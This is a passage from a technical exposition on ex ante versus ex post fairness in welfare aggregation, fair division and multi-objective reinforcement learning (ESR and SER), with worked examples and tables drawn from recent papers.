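Aggregation is purely ex ante when λ is 1 and purely ex post when λ is 0. Another approach randomises only among outcomes that are acceptable in themselves.

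### Averaging the two scores

In the running example, a coin toss gives two stakeholders (9, 1) or (1, 9), and the alternative gives them (4, 4) for certain. If W is Nash welfare in its product form, the toss scores 25 ex ante and 9 ex post, so its mixed score is 9 + 16λ. The certain option scores 16 in both orders, so the toss scores higher only if λ exceeds 7/16.

| Welfare function | Toss, ex post | Toss, ex ante | (4, 4) | Toss wins if λ exceeds |
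|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash (product) | 9 | 25 | 16 | 0.44 |
| Nash (geometric mean) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Nash (sum of logarithms) | 2.20 | 3.22 | 2.77 | 0.56 |
| Gini (weights ¾ and ¼) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Max-min | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.75 |

At λ = ½, the toss scores higher than (4, 4) under the product form of Nash welfare but lower under the logarithmic form. So a designer has to choose the exact formula for W before settling on λ = ½.

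Mixing the two orders produces rankings that neither order can produce alone. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two people gets a good worth 1, and W is a Gini function with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Prospect | Ex ante | Ex post | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each for certain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both get 1 or both get 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exactly one gets 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A always gets 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

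The mixed objective ranks tossing a coin for the good above always giving it to A, which agrees with Diamond. It also ranks "both or neither" above "exactly one", because "both or neither" always leaves the two people equal.

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler reach the same kind of ranking differently in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997). Their min-of-means rule attaches a weight to each person in each state of the world. It calculates a weighted average under several sets of weights and keeps the lowest. Mongin and Pivato illustrate the rule with four sets:

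| Set | A, heads | A, tails | B, heads | B, tails | Exactly one gets 1 | A always gets 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the "Exactly one gets 1" column, A wins on heads and B on tails, so the first entry is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The lowest scores in the last two columns are 0.4 and 0.3. The other two prospects score 0.5 under every set, so all four scores match the equal mix.

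The two rules can give different scores. If A gets 1 on heads and every other payoff is 0, the third set gives 0.1 and the equal mix gives 0.15. The min-of-means family includes the mixed Gini rule and many other rules, and Mongin and Pivato object that it isn't clear how to choose among them or what the weights mean. λ is therefore easier to explain to stakeholders than a list of weightings.

Other compromises add further terms. Mongin and Pivato mention a measure by Keeney and Winkler with separate terms for catastrophes, equal chances and equal results. *An Inequality Measure for Stochastic Allocations* applies a generalised Gini function to people's average allocations and adds a term for the correlation between people.

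### An argument that rules out both pure orders

Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, give a more principled reason to compromise. Under their key axiom, one prospect is at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and gives every person individual prospects that are at least as good. If it is also strictly better in some state or for some person, it is strictly better overall.

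The running example shows how much this requires. Suppose W is the Gini function with weights ¾ and ¼, and the designer judges each person's prospects by expected value.

- Compare the toss with a certain (5, 5). Each person expects 5 either way, but (5, 5) is better however the coin lands. The axiom therefore ranks (5, 5) strictly higher, whereas pure ex ante aggregation ranks them equally.
- Compare the toss with a certain (3, 3). The Gini function scores (9, 1), (1, 9) and (3, 3) equally, so the two prospects tie however the coin lands. But each person expects 5 from the toss, so the axiom ranks the toss strictly higher, whereas pure ex post aggregation ranks them equally.

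The toss must therefore be worth more than giving each person 3 and less than giving each person 5. Gajdos and Maurin prove more generally that when the two orders give different values for uncertain incomes, the social value must lie strictly between them. They make some further assumptions, such as that multiplying all incomes by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Their theorem doesn't determine where between the two values the social value lies, so the toss may or may not be better than (4, 4), and the weight on each order can vary from one prospect to another.

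Someone who thinks only results matter would reject the word "strictly" in the axiom. They would say that the toss and (3, 3) are equally good, since they are equally good however the toss lands. The axiom assumes that this view is wrong without giving a reason. It is a reasonable summary of what someone who already cares about both chances and results believes, but it won't convince anyone else.

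### Measuring how much someone cares about chances

*Social Preferences under Risk* (Saito, 2013) uses a weaker version of the axiom, which permits both pure orders as special cases. This gives a mixed score for one person with a stake in the outcome. The score has the same form as the formula above, with weight δ, but replaces the welfare function with the person's own payoff, minus α for each unit by which someone else has more (envy) and β for each unit by which someone else has less (guilt).

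In Saito's example, a man finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl. He can keep it secretly or toss a coin with his brother for it. If the ticket is worth 1, keeping it scores 1 − β. The toss gives each brother an expected ½, but it will leave the finder with either guilt or envy, so it scores

½ − ½(1 − δ)(α + β).

With α = 1 (envy) and β = 0.75 (guilt), keeping the ticket scores 0.25. The toss scores −0.375 for someone who cares only about results (δ = 0), so they would keep the ticket. It scores 0.325 for someone who cares mostly about chances (δ = 0.8), so they would toss.

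Saito also explains how to measure δ. Consider a coin toss that gives another person 1 or −1 and leaves everyone else at 0. Someone who cares only about chances is indifferent to it, because everyone's expected payoff is 0. If a person with α = 1 and β = 0.75 would accept an equal loss of up to 0.175 for everyone to avoid the toss, then δ = 1 − 2 × 0.175 / (α + β) = 0.8.

The model fits the finding that many people share a chance equally. Saito cites an experiment in which 60 people could take one euro, donate it to the Red Cross or randomise evenly between the two, and 25% randomised. But because the score is piecewise linear, the model predicts that people will either keep the whole chance or share it equally, unless they are indifferent. In Brock and colleagues' one-winner task, 27% of dictators gave some tokens but not exactly half. Choices like these therefore give only a rough estimate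 of δ. That estimate also describes people who might win the ticket themselves, whereas a designer needs a weight for people deciding fairly between others.

### What a mix inherits

Fleurbaey objects in *Assessing risky social situations* that a mix combines the drawbacks of both orders. For example, the Gini function with λ = ½ gives the toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) a score of 4.

| Certain alternative | Mixed rule chooses | What is wrong with the choice |
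|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 3.5) | The toss | It turns out worse however the coin lands |
| (4.5, 4.5) | The certain option | Both people prefer the toss |

The first choice violates statewise dominance, which pure ex post aggregation satisfies, and the second violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which pure ex ante aggregation satisfies. The mixed rule violates statewise dominance for equal amounts between 3 and the toss's mixed score, and the ex ante Pareto principle for amounts between that score and 5. Changing λ doesn't remove either violation. Raising it only widens the first range and narrows the second.

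Fleurbaey gives an example of the first fault on a larger scale. Suppose a change in the climate would benefit the high latitudes and harm the low ones in one scenario, and do the reverse in the other. The distribution of well-being would be much worse in either scenario, but nobody's expected utility would fall. Ex ante egalitarianism therefore treats the change as harmless. A mixed rule counts some of the harm but would still accept the change in exchange for a small rise in everyone's expected utility.

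A mix can also lead a system to toss a coin again after someone has lost. Under the Gini function with weights of ¾ and ¼, giving an indivisible good to one of two people scores ¼, and tossing a coin for it scores ¼ + ¼λ. For any λ above 0, another toss therefore scores higher than giving the good to the winner of the first, unless the system takes account of past chances.

Fleurbaey's own solution, the equally distributed equivalent, always respects statewise dominance but gives no credit for fair chances. Someone who wants to give them some credit may reasonably accept a small degree of both faults. The designer can use the table to set λ by asking which certain equal amount would be exactly as good as the toss. If the answer is 4.2, λ is 0.6 under this Gini function, and the designer can show stakeholders what that implies for the alternatives on either side.

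### Lotteries over acceptable outcomes

A mixed score still allows a terrible result if good enough chances make up for it. "Best of both worlds" fair division avoids this by requiring fairness in expectation and approximate fairness in every possible result.

*On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization* (Babaioff and Grofman, 2026) illustrates the idea with Alice and Bob dividing 11 identical goods. Giving all 11 to one of them at random is fair in expectation, since each expects 5.5, but one of them ends up with nothing. Tossing a coin to decide who gets six and who gets five gives the same expectation and guarantees each at least five. With only one good to divide, the two procedures are the same.

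Exact fairness is often impossible when goods can't be split, so researchers use approximations. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if any envy a person has of another's share would disappear if one suitable good were removed from that share. Another standard is the maximin share, which is the value a person could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into one bundle per person and receiving the worst bundle. Babaioff and Grofman describe earlier algorithms that make everyone envy-free in expectation and envy-free up to one good in every result. Another algorithm guarantees each of n people an expected value of at least 1/n of what they think all the goods are worth, and at least half their maximin share in every result.

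A designer could try to get these guarantees from a single objective by considering only lotteries that give everyone a proportional share in expectation, then choosing the one that minimises the sum of the variances of people's results. This works if everyone values the goods identically. The sum is then the average squared distance between the results and equal shares, so the chosen lottery can produce only the results closest to equality.

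Babaioff and Grofman prove that it fails if people's values differ, even with two people and two goods. In their example, Alice values the first good at 4 and the second at 96, and Bob values them at 38 and 62. Proportionality requires each person's expected value to be at least 50.

| Result | Alice's value | Bob's value | Chance if each gets one good | Chance with least variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
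| Alice gets the second good, Bob the first | 96 | 38 | 1/2 | 25/31 |
| Alice gets the first good, Bob the second | 4 | 62 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bob gets both | 0 | 100 | 0 | 6/31 |

Tossing a coin for who gets which good gives each person an expected value of 50, and the variances add up to 2,260. The other lottery reduces that sum to about 2,039, but it leaves Alice with nothing 19% of the time. Babaioff and Grofman show that several alternative objectives also fail, including minimising the largest variance and minimising the sum of the standard deviations.

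The example is a weaker objection than it sounds. Alice expects about 77 from the lottery with the least variance, compared with 50 from the coin toss, which leaves her with a good worth 4 half the time. Bob expects 50 from both lotteries and never gets less than 38. The lottery with the least variance scores higher even on ex post max-min, by about 31 to 21. The coin toss meets the standard in every result only because 4 out of 100 counts as acceptable for Alice. A designer who wants a guarantee should therefore set the minimum by asking what people need, and then check how much expected benefit is lost.

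### When goods arrive one at a time

Guaranteeing fairness in every result is much harder when a system must allocate each good before the next arrives, as a food bank does. In *Randomized Online Fair Division*, Chen and Long (2026) study a system that is given only the number of people in advance. It can easily achieve fairness in expectation by giving everything to one person chosen at random. But no algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the usual approximate fairness standards in every result.

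Randomising doesn't make it possible to guarantee a fair result. Any randomised algorithm can be turned into a deterministic one by giving each good in turn to the first person on the list who has a positive chance of getting it at that point. The result is always one that the randomised algorithm could have produced. If every such result were fair, the deterministic algorithm would be fair too, which earlier work had proved impossible.

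Chen and Long therefore look for results that are fair with high probability or on average. One of their standards uses the ratio of each person's share, plus the best single good they missed, to 1/n of the total value, where n is the number of people. If the system draws a recipient independently for each good, the worst-off person's average ratio shrinks towards zero as n grows. Chen and Long's algorithm instead offers the goods to people in a fixed order and gives each person exactly one out of every k goods of similar value that reach them. When n is large, everyone almost certainly gets a ratio of about 0.38 or more, and the procedure is still exactly fair in expectation.

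The gain comes from linking the random draws, so that someone who has just missed several valuable goods becomes more likely to get one. But the gain depends on the fairness standard: with n people, no algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of envy-freeness up to one good with a confidence above (n + 1)/(2n), which is 75% for two people and falls towards 50% for large groups.

### How demanding each order is

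Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026), in *Fair Prophets*, compare the two orders in a related problem. A decision-maker has a fixed budget to divide among n people. It learns how much each person would benefit per unit of budget only when that person's turn comes, and it can't change earlier decisions. The comparison is with a "prophet" who sees everyone's benefits in advance. If the decision-maker knows the probability distributions, it can always secure these fractions of the prophet's score:

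| Welfare function | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | ½ | ½ |
| Between the average and Nash welfare | ½ | At least 0.19 |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | ½ | 1 |
| More averse to inequality, up to max-min | ½ | 1/n |

The value for Nash welfare is 1 because knowing the benefits in advance cannot improve it. The geometric mean of people's utilities equals the geometric mean of their budget shares times the geometric mean of their benefits per unit, and equal shares maximise the first factor whatever the benefits turn out to be.

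Under max-min, people who benefit least per unit need the largest shares. The decision-maker must commit budget to the first person before knowing whether later people will need more. Mistakes in different runs can offset one another ex ante, but ex post each run must be balanced by itself. With ten people, the ex post guarantee is only 10% of what the prophet, who knows everyone's needs in advance, achieves.

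These fractions measure how much is lost under each order by not knowing the future, not how much a designer loses by optimising the wrong order. The ex ante advantage also depends on knowing the distributions. For welfare functions more averse to inequality than Nash welfare, Dütting and colleagues prove that the ex ante guarantee also falls to 1/n if the decision-maker has only a finite number of past samples.

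### The cost of optimising the wrong order

Facility location problems let us measure that loss directly. In Barak and Talgam-Cohen's example, two people live two units apart. Choosing one of their homes at random is optimal ex ante, but ex post it is twice as bad as choosing the best site.

A known alternative for people who live along a line picks each of the two outermost homes with probability ¼ and the midpoint between them with probability ½. In the example, each person still expects to travel one unit, but the expected longest journey falls from 2 to 1.5. With any number of people on a line, the rule remains optimal ex ante, and its ex post guarantee of 1.5 times the optimum is the best a truthful rule can achieve there. The designer doesn't have to choose between the two orders in this case, because several rules tie ex ante and some of them are much better ex post than picking a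 home at random.

This suggests optimising one order and then using the other to break ties, as a simple precaution. The same step replaces "all 11 goods to one person" with "six and five". But it isn't always enough. In Igarashi and Oh's fishing example, the division that was fair in expectation had a 0.0099 chance of leaving both people free of envy afterwards, compared with 0.99 for a division that was unfair in expectation.

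That gap came from an unexplored fishing ground that might hold 1,000 tons of fish or none. Igarashi and Oh prove that the conflict disappears under milder uncertainty. With two people, a division that is envy-free in expectation also has the highest chance of being envy-free afterwards if each item's value has the same distribution for both people and all the distributions belong to one suitable family. Catches that follow Poisson distributions, which often describe counts of random events, meet this condition.

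For example, suppose each of two items is independently worth 1 or 0 to each of two people, with equal probability. If each person takes one item, the chance that neither envies the other is ¾ × ¾, or about 56%. If one person takes both, the chance is 25%, because the other person must find both items worthless.

Even the highest possible chance of satisfying both people can be low. If the values vary continuously, so that ties never happen, each person is equally likely to prefer either bundle, and even the best division satisfies both only a quarter of the time. Calculating the exact chance is also computationally hard in general, whereas checking fairness in expectation is easy. A division that is fair in expectation is therefore a sensible starting point for ordinary, moderately variable goods, but the results need a separate check when there is a small chance of an enormous prize.

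### Randomising an algorithm's decisions

Systems that allocate loans, jobs or medical care usually rank applicants by a predicted score and accept those at the top. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 that fairness often requires some randomness when machine learning allocates scarce goods. In their view, an allocation should take account of everyone's claim to the good, and a strict ranking gives people with slightly weaker claims no chance.

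The obvious objection to lotteries is that they sometimes give the good to people who benefit less. Suppose there is one dose for two patients, whose chances of recovering with treatment are 0.52 and 0.50. An even lottery lowers the expected number of recoveries from 0.52 to 0.51, which is a small loss, especially if the predictions aren't accurate enough to tell the patients apart. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.3, an even lottery lowers expected recoveries from 0.9 to 0.6, and a lottery weighted three to one in favour of the first patient still lowers them to 0.75. The case for a lottery is therefore much stronger among candidates who would benefit about equally than across a whole list of applicants.

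A model's prediction errors are not a fair lottery, even if they make the ranking partly random. The same applicant may lose for the same reason every time, and at every institution that uses the model.

Randomising can also improve fairness between groups without making the decision-maker worse off. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) studies lending with a German credit dataset, comparing the lender's expected profit with how borrowers in different social groups fare on average. A lender who cares only about profit has no reason to randomise, because the best policy is to approve everyone whose probability of repayment is above a threshold. But when the aim was also to reduce the gap between groups, randomised policies achieved a smaller gap than fixed thresholds for the same profit.

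Suppose two policies earn the same profit, but one gives two groups average utilities of (6, 2) and the other gives them (2, 6). Each policy leaves a gap of 4. Choosing between them with equal probability for each applicant gives both groups an expected utility of 4, so the expected gap disappears. If the policies instead gave (6, 2) and (5, 3), both would favour the same group, and an even mix would leave a gap of 3, halfway between the original gaps. Randomising removes inequality only if the policies favour different groups, though a mix can still be useful if no single policy offers the same balance of profit and fairness.

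The cost of fairness to the lender also depended heavily on how Gupta and colleagues measured fairness. With separate thresholds for each group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit if the aim was to help the worse-off group. Eliminating the gap between groups reduced profit to below 75% of the maximum.

These measures use each group's expected utility, so they are ex ante. If the lender draws separately for each of thousands of applicants, rather than once for the whole year, the groups' actual averages will also be close to equal. The groups then get both fair chances and fair results, although two applicants with the same chance of repaying can still get different decisions.

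## Training an agent under each order

The designer also needs an agent that can learn a good policy under the chosen order. Standard reinforcement learning breaks a long task into single steps. In Q-learning, for example, the agent estimates the total future reward from taking each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. This works for a weighted sum of the stakeholders' rewards. With other welfare functions it can fail, for different reasons under ESR (score each run, then average) and SER (average the runs, then score).

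### Why step-by-step learning fails

The standard method relies on the Bellman equation, in which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Past rewards don't appear in the equation because they add the same amount to every option, so they can't change which option is best.

Under ESR they can. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, write the problem as

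max E[W(past + future)] ≠ W(past) + max E[W(future)].

If the past has favoured one stakeholder, a future that favours the other may be best, so the agent can't plan without taking the past into account.

Under SER, the difficulty comes from other runs. Suppose an agent can choose between (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), and W is the sum of logarithms. If the policy's average returns are (x, y), a small increase counts 1/x for the first stakeholder and 1/y for the second. The value of doing each action slightly more often therefore depends on the rest of the policy:

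| Current average returns | Value of (9, 1) | Value of (4, 4) | Value of (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 2.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| (5, 5) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| (1, 9) | 9.1 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

No single Q-value for an action can be right in every row.

### Adding past rewards to the state

The usual remedy under ESR is an augmented state, which adds the rewards accumulated so far in the run to the agent's ordinary state. If runs have a fixed length, the augmented state also includes the time step.

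An agent can do much worse if it doesn't know what users have already received, as an example from Fan and colleagues shows. At the start of each run, one of n users, chosen at random, receives one unit. The agent then chooses one user to leave out and gives one unit to everyone else. An agent that knows who received the first unit leaves that user out, so everyone ends with 1 and Nash welfare (as a geometric mean) is 1. An agent that sees only the current state has to guess. It is right one time in n, and otherwise someone ends with nothing and Nash welfare is 0. Its expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, or 0.1 with ten users.

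In the AETDICE paper, Kim and colleagues also change the reward, using the same idea as QFair's training. If F is the function that scores a run's totals (under ESR, the welfare function), a step with reward r earns

F(past + r) − F(past).

For the first step it is simply F(r). For example, suppose F is the product and a run has three steps:

| Step | Reward | Totals so far | Product | Transformed reward |
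|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (3, 3) | 9 | 6 |

The transformed rewards add up to 9, the product of the final totals. Their sum always equals the final score, because each intermediate score is added at one step and subtracted at the next. Maximising the expected sum of transformed rewards therefore maximises E[F(R)], where R is the run's return, so standard algorithms work again.

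Kim and colleagues give a two-step case in which the best action depends on what the stakeholders have already received. The second step offers the same three actions as before.

| Reward at the first step | Product after (9, 1) | Product after (4, 4) | Product after (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| (2, 0) | 11 | 24 | 27 |

The agent should choose (4, 4) if the first step gave nobody anything, and (1, 9) if it gave the first stakeholder 2.

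An earlier method gave the agent the whole score at the end of the run. This has the same optimum, but the agent gets no signal during the run about which actions helped. Both versions need a way to handle totals of 0 when taking logarithms, because log 0 is undefined. Fan and colleagues add a small constant to each total first. The choice of constant matters if people often end up with nothing, because a total of 0 scores about −4.6 with a constant of 0.01 and −13.8 with 0.000001.

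The main drawback of augmented states is their number. If each of five stakeholders can have ten different totals, one ordinary state can become 100,000 augmented ones.

### Learning from complete runs

An agent can also avoid the Bellman equation by learning from complete runs. Diederik Roijers, Denis Steckelmacher and Ann Nowé did this in 2018 with expected utility policy gradient. As Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the agent finishes a run, applies the utility function to the full return, and adjusts its policy to reduce

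−Σ u(past + future) × log(probability of the chosen action),

where the sum covers every step of the run. Actions from high-scoring runs become more likely. The policy still takes past rewards as an input, since the best action may depend on them.

Hayes and colleagues propose two planning methods. In both, the agent simulates many ways the rest of the run could go, adds the rewards from each simulation to those it has already collected, and calculates the utility of each total. The first method averages these utilities. The second, distributional Monte Carlo tree search, also keeps an approximate probability distribution over each action's expected utility to help it decide which actions to explore. Both beat earlier ESR methods in their tests, but require a way to simulate the environment.

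Taking account of the past can also make an agent reckless. Hayes and colleagues mention investment bankers before the 2008 crash who had guaranteed salaries and received bonuses only for good returns. A banker who was already losing money could earn a bonus only by taking more risk. An ESR agent whose utility function has a threshold will also take more risk if playing it safe would leave it below the threshold.

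### Why expected Nash welfare is hard to maximise

The ESR problem is hard even with a perfect model of the environment. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, even when nothing in the environment is random. This means that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in every case.

The proof turns the division of indivisible goods into a learning task. Each state is an item, each action gives the item to one person, and the reward is that person's value for it. A good policy therefore gives a good division, and earlier work had shown that finding a division with nearly the highest Nash welfare is hard.

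Under SER the same task is easy, because the agent can give an item to each of two people half the time. This gives the same expected returns as cutting the item in half, and divisible goods are much simpler to allocate. The hardness result concerns the worst case. With two stakeholders and small whole-number rewards, there are few possible totals, so planning over augmented states is practical.

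For larger problems, Fan and colleagues propose Welfare Q-learning, which estimates each user's expected future reward for each action. It adds these estimates to the rewards each user has already received, then chooses the action that maximises the welfare of the totals. They prove that the estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal.

The algorithm has a further problem when transitions are random, because it averages future rewards before applying the welfare function. Suppose one action leads to (9, 1) or (1, 9) with equal probability and another leads to (4, 4). Ignoring discounting, the stored estimates are (5, 5) and (4, 4), so the agent chooses the gamble. But the algorithm's stated goal is to maximise expected Nash welfare, which is higher for (4, 4).

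The algorithm nevertheless did well in two simulations, one with a taxi serving several routes and one with an agent gathering three kinds of resource. It achieved higher average Nash welfare per run than either the best weighted sum or the same estimates used without past rewards. In the taxi task, a much simpler policy came close by serving one route for 227 time steps and then switching to the next. The simpler policy did less well in the resource task, where it concentrated on one kind of resource and ignored useful resources of other kinds nearby.

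### When the welfare function is still undecided

If the stakeholders haven't agreed on a welfare function before training, the designer can train a set of policies and let the stakeholders choose one later. For that choice, the designer needs to keep only each policy's average returns under SER, but the whole distribution of its returns under ESR.

One lottery in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* gives (−20, 1) or (20, 3) with equal probability. Another gives (0, 2) with probability 0.9 and (5, 2) with probability 0.1. Their averages are (0, 2) and (0.5, 2), so nobody would choose the first lottery under SER. But under ESR, it could be the better choice for someone who needs at least 20 of the first objective.

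Hayes and colleagues therefore compare cumulative probabilities. With two objectives, one policy ESR-dominates another if its chance of both returns being at or below their thresholds is no higher for any pair of thresholds and lower for at least one pair. The designer keeps the policies that no other policy dominates, which form the ESR set. A coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) and a certain (4, 4) both stay in the set because neither dominates the other. At thresholds of (4, 4), this chance is 0 for the toss and 1 for the certain option, while at (9, 1) it is ½ for the toss and 0 for the certain option.

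This test is unsafe for some fairness rules. Its proof assumes that an increase in one return never makes an increase in the other more valuable, and both max-min and the product form of Nash welfare break that assumption. In the earlier comparison of shared risks, "exactly one gets 1" dominates "both or neither" because it never leaves both people at 0 and the two options tie at every other threshold. A designer who used the test would therefore discard "both or neither", even though ex post max-min and the product both rank it higher.

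A safer test discards a policy only if the designer can match each of its possible outcomes with an outcome of another policy that is equally likely and at least as good for everyone. Hayes and colleagues tried their own method only on problems with a single decision, so the size of the ESR set in longer tasks is also unclear.

### Rewards after deployment

Unlike an ordinary agent, an agent with an augmented state still needs rewards after it has finished learning, because its next action depends on what each stakeholder has already received. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that earlier research had overlooked this.

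In the paper's example, the first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the agent then chooses one of the same two rewards to add. Under max-min, an agent that sees the first reward always reaches (4, 4) and scores 4. An agent that can't see it ends with (4, 4) half the time and otherwise with (8, 0) or (0, 8), for an average score of 2. For that agent, a different route that always gives (3, 3) would be better.

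The best policy therefore depends on what the agent can observe after deployment. Robots often train with motion-capture sensors or thermal cameras that they won't have once deployed. An assistant that serves several people might no longer be able to observe how satisfied each person was with its earlier decisions.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards. Under ESR, they recommend using the predicted rewards during the agent's training too, so that it learns to take the safe route. If the agent trained on real rewards and switched to predictions later, the model in the example would predict (2, 2) for the first step, a total that the agent never encountered in training.

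The problem does not arise when the current state already determines the past rewards, as it may if nothing is random or if rewards arrive only at the end of a run.

### Optimising how often the agent does each thing

For SER, the designer can optimise the whole policy at once. Let d(s, a, t) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. Each stakeholder's expected return is the sum of these visit frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards. The problem is then to

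maximise W(Σ d(s, a, t) × r(s, a)),

subject to three conditions:

- No frequency is negative.
- At the first step, the frequencies match the probabilities of the starting states.
- At every later step, the frequency of being in a state equals the total probability of arriving there from the step before.

The conditions are linear, so if W is concave this is a convex programme, and any local optimum is global. The policy's probability of taking an action in a given state is the frequency of that action in that state divided by the frequency of the state. The agent doesn't need to remember past rewards, because the expected returns depend only on these frequencies.

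For the three actions in the running example, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and a sum of logarithms as W, the programme is to maximise

log(9p₁ + 4p₂ + p₃) + log(p₁ + 4p₂ + 9p₃).

The solution is p₁ = p₃ = ½, with a score of log 25. The best deterministic policy always chooses (4, 4) and scores only log 16. Randomising helps because it reaches averages, such as (5, 5), that no single action provides.

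A weighted sum can't replace this programme, even with the right weights. At (5, 5) the right weights are equal, but with equal weights, (9, 1), (1, 9) and every mixture of them have the same sum, 10. An agent trained on the sum could therefore always choose (9, 1).

### What value-based learning misses

Solving the programme directly requires known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. Many researchers have instead extended Q-learning to several objectives. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, tested how often this approach finds the best SER policy when transitions are random.

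Their test task, Space Traders, has just two decisions. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, and each time the agent chooses one of three routes. The indirect route is slow but always succeeds, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time, and teleporting is instant but succeeds only 85% of the time. The aim is to minimise average travel time while completing at least 88% of trips. Both objectives belong to one operator, but the same difficulty arises if they belong to different stakeholders. A preprint of the study, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), lists the average results of all nine deterministic policies, including these:

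| Outward, return | Trips completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, indirect | 100% | 22.0 |
| Indirect, direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct, indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Direct, direct | 81% | 12.6 |
| Teleport, indirect | 85% | 8.5 |

The best of the nine policies is to take the direct route out and the indirect route back. In 20 training runs of 20,000 trips each, Q-learning found it once. It settled on the indirect route out and the direct route back 13 times, on the indirect route both ways four times, and twice on a policy that missed the 88% target.

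At planet B, the agent wrongly learns to fly back directly, because the direct route from there is faster than the indirect one and succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the target. But the agent's estimates at B leave out the ships that set out directly and never reached B. Adding past rewards to the state doesn't help, since every ship that reaches B has the same record of success so far.

Random variation in the estimates makes the results less stable. A lucky series of successes sometimes made taking the direct route both ways look acceptable, although that policy completes only 81% of trips. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, the estimates settled and all 20 runs produced the same wrong policy, taking the indirect route out and the direct route back.

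They then tried three repairs, again with a falling learning rate:

- Giving a reward of −1 for a failed trip led to the best policy in all 20 runs. But when they added a state between the risky choice and the failure, the agent went back to the wrong policy.
- Keeping statistics on runs that never reach the current state also worked in all 20 runs. It failed when they swapped the travel times of the two legs, which made a different policy best.
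- Making the agent commit to a whole policy at the start of each run worked in all but one run across the variants. But the number of policies grows too fast for this to be practical: ten states with three actions each already allow 59,049.

Ding and colleagues considered only deterministic policies, which some applications require. If the operator allows randomising, the ship can do better than the policy they were looking for by teleporting out with probability 0.8, taking the indirect route out otherwise, and always returning indirectly. It completes 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 100% = 88% of trips in an average time of 11.2, compared with 14.5. A programme over visit frequencies would find this policy directly, because the 88% target is another linear condition.

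For larger problems, Ding and colleagues recommend studying policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy as a whole.

### One algorithm for both orders

AETDICE, the algorithm of Kim and colleagues, combines the transformed reward with the programme over visit frequencies. It maximises

G(E[F(R)]).

F transforms the returns of each run, and G combines the averages. This gives SER when F leaves the returns unchanged and G is the welfare function, and ESR when F contains the welfare function and G only adds. Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with the same payoffs as the running example. Their SER policy scores log 25 under SER but log 9 under ESR, while their ESR policy, which always chooses (4, 4), scores log 16 under both. A policy that maximises a weighted sum with unequal weights picks one of the lopsided actions and scores log 9 under both.

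The algorithm is offline, which means that it learns from recorded runs without trying new actions. It works as follows:

1. For every step in the records, calculate the totals so far and add them to the state, along with the time step.
2. Replace each reward with its transformed version.
3. Find the visit frequencies that maximise G, minus a penalty for departing from the frequencies in the records.
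4. Train a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that the solution uses more often than the records do.

In the third step, the algorithm learns a weight for each transformed return. At the solution, this weight equals the effect on G of a small increase in that return. The fourth step gives an action more weight if its weighted reward plus the value of the next state exceeds the value of the current state. This resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the weights on the returns change with the policy's average results.

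The records have to cover combinations of states and past rewards. If no recorded run reached a state after favouring the first stakeholder, the agent has no evidence about what to do in that state with that history. Ordinary offline learning is less strict, because the records only have to cover states and actions.

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on a taxi that serves two groups of passengers, one passenger at a time, in runs of 50 steps. The ESR policy served both groups in all 100 runs. Each run of the SER policy served only one group, so service was balanced only when averaged across runs. At a point where the taxi had already served the first group three times, the ESR policy sent it to the second group, while the SER policy kept it serving the first.

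In another task, an agent moves through a maze with three goals and earns more the closer it stays to each. Kim and colleagues scored every policy under both criteria:

| Policy trained for | ESR score | SER score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | 6.79 | 10.15 | 86 |
| A compromise | 4.72 | 11.14 | 120 |
| SER | −0.19 | 12.81 | 214 |

Balancing the goals within every run reduced the total reward by more than half, because the agent had to spend time travelling between goals. A simpler ESR method that applied an existing offline algorithm to the augmented states scored 7.20 on ESR, so a designer who only wants ESR may not need AETDICE.

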